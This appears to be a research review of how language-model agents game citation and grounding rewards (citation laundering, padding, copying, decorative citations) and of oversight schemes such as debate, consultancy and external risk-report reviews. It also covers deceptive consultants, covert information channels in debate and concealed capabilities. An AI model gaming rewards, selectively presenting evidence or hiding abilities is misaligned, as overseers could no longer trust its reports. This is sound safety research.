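They took saved answers from Qwen3-8B, introduced one kind of violation into each while leaving the wording of the answer alone, and scored both versions. An attack succeeded if the faulty version scored at least as high as the original. For unretrieved passages, which Liu and colleagues call citation laundering, they tried up to eight replacements per answer and counted the highest-scoring one as the worst case. These are the success rates on 593 questions:

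| Reward | No search | Unretrieved passage, worst case | Nonexistent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 6.66% | 0% |
| Base and penalty L | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base and a broader bundle of penalties | 0% | 3.37% | 0% |

The base reward already handled two of the faults. It also deducted about 0.08 points for an unretrieved citation, but this was sometimes too little, presumably because a passage the agent never found can match the answer better than one it found. The worst case uses the benchmark's hidden labels to choose the replacement. Without those labels, the attack still succeeded 4.30% of the time under the base reward.

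With no successes in 593 questions, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/593), or 0.50%. The result also held on saved answers from four models, where the worst-case attack succeeded 13.69% of the time under the base reward and never with penalty L.

### How extra penalties cancel each other

The broader bundle includes penalty L and several others, so one would expect it to be at least as strict. One of the others deducts 0.8 points for citing a passage outside the list that the benchmark's annotators marked as supporting the answer. In one saved case, the agent had cited a passage that it had retrieved but that was not on the list. Replacing it with an unretrieved passage changed the score as follows:

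| Penalties counted | Effect of the swap on the score |
|---|---|
| Base reward only | +0.81375 |
| Penalty L added (−1.2) | −0.38625 |
| Annotators' list penalty no longer applies (+0.8) | +0.41375 |

With penalty L alone, the swap loses points. Under the bundle, the original answer was already paying the 0.8 penalty, and the swap escapes it. In general,

change in score = change under base reward − Σ penalty × (fault after − fault before)

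If the swap removes a fault, the bracket is −1 and the penalty raises the altered answer's score. Extra penalties therefore cannot make an attack easier as long as no attack removes a fault they punish. Under the bundle, the worst-case attack succeeded on 13.92% of answers that already carried the annotators' penalty and on 0.22% of the rest.

This weakness doesn't show in average scores. The worst-case swap lowered the score by an average of 2.13 points under the bundle and 1.69 with penalty L alone, so a developer comparing averages would have chosen the bundle. The bundle also penalised about a quarter of the answers that met the basic citation rules, mostly because the annotators' lists don't include every passage that supports an answer.

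### What the penalty did in training

Liu and colleagues then trained two policies that differed only in whether the reward included penalty L. The detector fired in just 18 of 58,368 training answers, spread over seven groups of eight, and GRPO cancelled the penalty completely in two of those groups. This happens when every answer in a group has the same fault. Each loses 1.2 points, the group mean also falls by 1.2, and the advantages stay the same. (The counts don't quite fit this explanation. Two full groups of eight, plus at least one fault in each of the other five, would make at least 21 faults.)

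Training with the penalty did not reduce how often the policy cited unretrieved passages on its own. In 3,840 test answers from each policy, the one trained on the base reward never did this, and the one trained with the penalty did it seven times. Seven cases are too few to show that the penalty made things worse, and the fault was too rare for the penalty to reduce it much.

The penalised policy's citation precision was 2.0 points higher, and its unsupported citations were 1.7 points less common. But the penalty changed the advantages in only five of about 7,300 groups, and the researchers trained only one policy per reward, so chance differences between the runs could easily explain the improvement. The audit is good evidence about which answers the reward favours, and the training runs add little to that evidence.

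### Padding, measured against an exact checker

In most experiments on flawed rewards, nobody can measure the true quality of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task where a program can measure it. The model being trained explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible situations. The model's "citations" are the features it names as reasons, not documents. For any decision, the program can list the smallest sets of features that determine it regardless of the other features.

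The true score combines precision (the share of the cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a deciding set that the policy cites), minus small deductions for length and wrong decisions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a checker that computes this score exactly and, in separate runs, against seven kinds of flawed checkers. The exact checker scored every output in every run, but its scores influenced training only when the model was trained against it.

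One flawed checker tests only for *sufficiency*, which means that the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Adding more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. If three features settle a decision, the scores are:

| Features cited | Sufficiency | Precision | Recall | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those three and five others | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 |

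The policy learned to pad its citations with extra features. In two runs, the average number of features it cited rose from between five and six to 7.5 and 8.6. A checker that measured only recall had the same weakness. The table shows each run's true score on held-out rules after training. Before training, the model scored 0.731.

| Checker used as the reward | True score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
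| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 0.692 | Padding |
| Decision only, ignoring reasons | 0.714 | Almost every answer got full marks, so training stalled |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | Weak training signal |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

Random errors did about as much damage as padding, but a developer could have noticed them because the noisy checker's own scores ended low, at 0.52 and 0.35. The sufficiency checker reported 0.940 at the end of its first run, although the true score had fallen to 0.667, so that run would have looked like a success without the exact checker.

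The average loss relative to exact training was 0.218 in the original runs. In ten further runs with different software and settings, including a second model, the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, and three of those results were within the margin of error. Arunkumar and colleagues tested and ruled out several explanations for the difference. It seems well established that padding does harm for this task, but nobody can yet predict how much.

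They recommend adding a precision term to such rewards and testing a checker before training a model on its verdicts. Their test measures how often the checker gives the worse of two explanations a higher score. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency checker and 50%, no better than chance, for the checker that ignored reasons.

### A charge for searching

Checkers of documents can reward padding too. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical agent that searches guidelines, drug data and research abstracts. Their checker takes the most supportive passage among those cited for a claim, so an extra citation can raise a claim's score but never lower it. To discourage the agent from retrieving and citing as much as possible, they charge for searches, up to a budget of eight:

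reward = correct × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × min(searches / 8, 1)

The gate is 1 if every claim has a citation that supports it with a score above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A failed gate also replaces the support score with −0.5.

An extra search lowers the reward by only 0.1/8, or 0.0125 points, while a correct answer that passes the gate earns more than a full point. The agent should therefore search again whenever it has a fair chance of making a failing claim pass. The penalty also applies only to searches, so the agent can cite everything it has already found without losing any reward. Unsurprisingly, the penalty had little effect. Without it, 5.8% of claims were uncited or unsupported by their citations, compared with 4.7% in the full system.

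Removing the gate had a larger effect, raising the figure to 12.8%. Chen and colleagues also trained an agent only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of uncited or unsupported claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The agent had learned to answer from parametric knowledge and add citations for show. When they replaced its retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the full system. In one answer, it recommended the right diabetes drug but wrote that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had found 14% fewer, and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths.

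The agent's choice of evidence can influence every part of this reward except the reference answer. Having that fixed answer limits how much reward the agent can gain from one-sided evidence, but open research questions usually don't have a reference answer.

### Copying as a way to score well

Even when the policy has no control over which passages it receives, it can raise its support score by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they had copied. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the support rates for copied sentences and the model's own, then

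reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With those rates, increasing ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the reward from 0.91 to 0.95, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, alone and with two common defences. A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, and a copy penalty charges it for copied words. Except for length, the figures are percentages:

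| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Each defence raised the reward, but the model switched from copying to empty sentences and refusals.

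A copied sentence is as reliable as its source, so a model that copies the misprinted brochure gets the full reward for stating the wrong year. Copying is harmless if readers want quotations, as Pham and colleagues note, but the reward then doesn't measure whether the model can be trusted to write in its own words.

Their correction, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and fewer than half of its words are in runs of five or more words copied verbatim. The training program compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question. A copied sentence therefore always ranks last, whereas under ordinary GRPO it would share the advantage of a high-scoring answer that contained it.

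The researchers tested four models on five datasets each. In all 20 combinations, the correction lowered the error rate among the models' own sentences, by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences. They also copied less and refused less often. Human annotators checked one of the models and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2%.

The method detects only verbatim copying, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own work. The trained models also refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer, even though refusing would be better. Two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers about the same as the original model's, so the gain in reliability did not make the answers noticeably better overall.

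### Where the fixes act

| What the fix changes | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | A precision term; a test of its rankings before training | A relevant but one-sided passage still scores well |
| Access to evidence | Exact quotation; a search log that the policy can't edit; no way to alter web pages | The policy still chooses what to search for and cite |
| The reward | Penalty L; the gate; the search charge; credit by sentence | Penalties can cancel, or push the policy towards another shortcut |

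Limiting the model's access protects the other fixes. Penalty L depends on an accurate search log, which signed tool receipts could protect from tampering. Nakano and colleagues allowed WebGPT to search and follow links but not to fill in forms. They warn that a model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever discovered it.

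A developer can also grade the finished model with a different checker from the one used in training, as Chen and colleagues and Pham and colleagues did. This shows whether the model has merely learned the training checker's quirks, but it doesn't expose one-sided evidence if both checkers read the same selection.

The positive sleeping-pill report would pass nearly all of these tests, because it is real, the policy retrieved it, one citation is enough, and the policy can describe it in its own words. Showing the checker everything the policy retrieved would expose the nineteen negative reports, but training would favour search queries that return only the positive one. To prevent that, a person or another model has to search for evidence too. This is why both WebGPT's and GopherCite's developers suggested debate, in which a second model is rewarded for finding what the first left out.

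## Weaker judges who see only what stronger models show them

Using an opponent to look for omitted evidence is one idea in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people or weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally able models argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A consultant is both writer and caller because it makes the claim and picks the evidence. In a debate, two callers with opposite interests supply the judge's evidence.

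### Quotations from a story the judge has not read

In the most common experiment, the debaters read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, but the judge doesn't. The judge sees a question about the story, two possible answers, the arguments, and any short passages the debaters quote. Because the story is fictional, general knowledge is of little use.

Software compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches as verified. This guarantees that the words are in the story but, as with GopherCite's exact quotes, it doesn't prevent selective quotation. The software also can't check whether the source is right, which would matter if the question were about the world rather than a story.

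Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran this experiment with people, many of them from New York University's debate team, because they wanted skilled debaters. Each consultant had an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges could stop whenever they liked, and their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05·t

where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who declares 50% at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so by this measure the typical judge would have done better not to talk to the consultant at all.

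Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so a larger amount of verified quotation does not show that the evidence was selected fairly. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. The 52% and 46% figures are rough because each appears to be based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

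*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and consultants, and both humans and models as judges. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in the two studies.

| Study | Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74 | 84 |
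| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in the earlier study. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. The good result for GPT-4's consultancies therefore probably doesn't carry over to more capable models.

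Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Rewarding models for convincing citations during training creates the same problem.

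*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate had a clear advantage only on the tasks that hid a source text from the judge, and even there judges did better when given the text. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

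Much of debate's benefit in the story experiments may therefore come from showing the judge the relevant passages. This is encouraging for the problem of selective evidence, but it is weaker support for the broader hope that debate improves judges' reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When the model faced an opponent, judges followed its wrong choices much less often and its right choices only slightly less often.

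### A critic for answers the judge can already see

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate where nothing was hidden. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, then decided whether it agreed with the solution. After two rounds of argument, a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison for debate than in the earlier studies.

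The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score over consultancy. It also shows, from a review of transcripts, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
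|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant.

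Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate succeeded and neither held in the other two, so the study can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to tell whether the rule holds generally. Testing for these conditions would still be useful to a developer before relying on a critic. The more obvious test is whether the strong model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

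Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Those judges also scored within three points of the critic. A developer could therefore get about the same accuracy from the critic's verdict alone, and the judge is worth adding mainly if the developer trusts it more than the critic.

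The judge had the whole problem and the whole solution in every case. The critic could help it read that evidence better, which lowers the error rate when the evidence is sound (a in the earlier formula). The experiment doesn't test whether a critic would find something the proposer had withheld.

### When an opponent can repair selective evidence

Suppose a model argues that the sleeping pill works and quotes the one positive report out of twenty. If its opponent can read the maker's files, it can quote the negative reports or reveal that there were twenty tests. Unlike the buyers in disclosure theory, the judge doesn't have to guess what is missing.

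How much this helps depends on what the judge makes of it. Take the earlier figures, in which half of all such pills work and a test comes out positive for 80% of working pills and 5% of worthless ones. If each side quotes one report and the judge treats the two as a fair sample, the odds that the pill works are

(0.80 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.95) ≈ 3.4 to 1

or a probability of 77%. A second negative report lowers it to 41%. Giving both sides equal space can therefore make lopsided evidence look balanced. The opponent does better to state the total, but a judge who doesn't know why the number of tests matters may ignore it. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts.

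The opponent must also have access to the omitted material. In the story experiments, both debaters had the full text. If only the insurer's software can open the policy files, an opponent that receives the same three passages as the judge can criticise how the software interprets them but can't show the judge an exclusion that the software left out.

Debate fails when both sides depend on the same false source. Suppose two models argue about the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and may quote only a brochure that misprints the year as 1923. Only the model defending 1923 can support its answer with a verified quotation. The correct answer, 1932, loses even though both debaters have been given the rules and the software checks every quotation correctly.

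Debate also fails when neither side gains by disclosing a relevant fact. Suppose two models argue about which of two sleeping pills works better, and both pills are addictive. The addiction risk doesn't favour either answer, so neither model has a reason to mention it. The judge may correctly pick the more effective pill, but a patient who acts on the verdict still won't know about the risk.

Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, debaters are free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the form of debate they analyse, a debater reports a probability at each step, and the verifier tolerates small errors. The debater can therefore adjust its reports slightly without losing, and these adjustments can carry information about something the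 judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure the information in the transcript, not its effect on a judge, so they show that a debater can pass on extra information but not that it would change anyone's mind. They propose checking for errors that persist across rounds, which reduces how much information a debater can pass on this way but makes more work for the verifier.

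### The oracle that both debaters consult

The strongest mathematical guarantees for debate also depend on the evidence. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a long computation that sometimes queries an *oracle*, a black box that returns yes or no to each query. In one of the paper's protocols, debater A reports each step of the computation, and debater B can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. The verifier then checks only that step, querying the oracle if necessary. If B never objects, the verifier accepts A's final answer.

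The verifier needs only a fixed number of questions to the oracle, however long the computation is. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's work stays manageable too, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. With an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, the guarantee for an input x is

the verifier accepts x exactly when Mᴼ(x) = 1

where Mᴼ(x) is the result of running the computation with the oracle's answers. If the oracle's answers vary, as people's judgements do, the honest debater wins with high probability instead of always.

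Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle O mainly to represent human judgement, but they also let it represent search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. The debaters and the verifier all consult the same oracle, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also specifies. If someone replaces O with a false source F, the theorem still holds, but it now guarantees the result of running M with F's answers.

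In the example of the archive search that stopped at 20 documents, let M be the instruction to search for 1920, count the listed documents and compare the count with the claim. With that search tool as the oracle, the claim "exactly 20" passes, and a debater who defends the real number, 4,772, loses. Suppose instead that M goes through all 17,807 documents and queries the oracle for the date of each. The count is then 4,772, and the verifier can settle a dispute by looking up a single document. The protocol makes it feasible to check this second computation, but someone has to realise that it is the right one to run.

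Debate also needs two suitable debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two models may not be equally able and that both may be untruthful. They look for proofs that need only one model. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is also usually dealing with only one model.

### Conditions for trusting a single adviser

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can rely on one model that may be trying to deceive them. The person questions the model about a fixed claim, carries out checks, and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. Their limit on false acceptance requires that:

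- each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model says;
- the person's own rate of error in carrying out the checks has a known limit;
- the person sets the standard for acceptance in advance and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and compares it with fixed records. If a share f of the requirements are violated, the chance that k independent random checks all miss the problem is

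(1 − f)ᵏ

If five of 20 requirements are violated, 11 random checks bring this chance below 5%. If only one is violated, it takes 59, and the organiser would do better to go through all 20 requirements. More checks also make a correct schedule more likely to fail by mistake. If the model and the organiser together handle each check properly 98% of the time, a correct schedule has about an 80% chance of passing 11 checks, but only about a 30% chance of passing 59.

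Consultancy with verified quotations doesn't meet the first condition. A consultant who picks the quotations can find one that passes verification whether or not the claim is true, so a hundred verified quotations are no stronger evidence than one. In the schedule example, the organiser chooses what to check, and the model can't alter the records. But if the records leave out a speaker's other commitment, the schedule can pass every check and still have a conflict.

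Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure with two language models, one acting as the verifier. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not others. No people took part, so the simulations can't establish how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition from the theory of computation. Their single-model proofs work when the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest model then has to misreport many answers, and a verifier can catch it by checking a random sample. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of answers, a few hundred checks are enough. (A second method instead requires the oracle to have a particular algebraic structure.)

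Judges are not robust when selective evidence hides a single decisive fact, as it often does. For example, one clause that excludes basements can reverse the answer to an insurance question, and a random sample from a long policy will probably miss it. An opponent rewarded for finding that clause is much more likely to find it.

### Who fetches the evidence

These results suggest comparing oversight methods by who chooses the evidence.

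| Who fetches it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judged model | It knows where the relevant material is | It can leave out whatever hurts its case |
| An opponent | It gains by finding what the model left out | It needs access, skill and a reason to disclose |
| The overseer | The model can't steer a random check or an independent search | The overseer has the least time and expertise, and the search can return planted pages |
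| A third party | It can bring other sources and has less at stake in the verdict | It often depends on the judged party for access |

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own account of its work can mislead its judges. Letting the judged model fetch the evidence takes the fewest resources but is the weakest arrangement. Judges can still use the model's citations as a list of places to look.

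The best choice among the other methods depends on the kind of error expected. Random checks by the overseer work well for errors spread through a large body of work, such as a schedule full of conflicts, while an opponent is better suited to finding a small omission that decides the question. Neither method helps if everyone relies on the same false source, so someone has to bring in a different source.

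### What an outside reviewer took on trust

AI developers now publish reports arguing that their models pose little risk, and outside reviewers sometimes assess these arguments. The developer making the argument also holds most of the evidence, so reviewers depend on the developer to share it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this dependence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

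METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR then sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR also received estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model, but couldn't verify them directly.

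Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The risk report stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five had initially given answers that pointed to a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five, and told METR privately that one of them never directly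 answered the question.

A checker given only the published summary would have found the word "none" well supported. METR learned of the missing answer by asking Anthropic for more information, and even then saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR also pointed out that the lowest option on the survey was "less than 50%", so even that answer would fall far short of showing that a risk is very low.

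METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it called the company's evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had not selected these sources, and a reviewer of an unreleased model would mostly lack such sources.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 review. METR reports that the company redacted nothing, and METR hopes to limit such powers to redaction in future. Outside reviews also have to be requested. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the company's next risk report, in August 2026, but did not, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.
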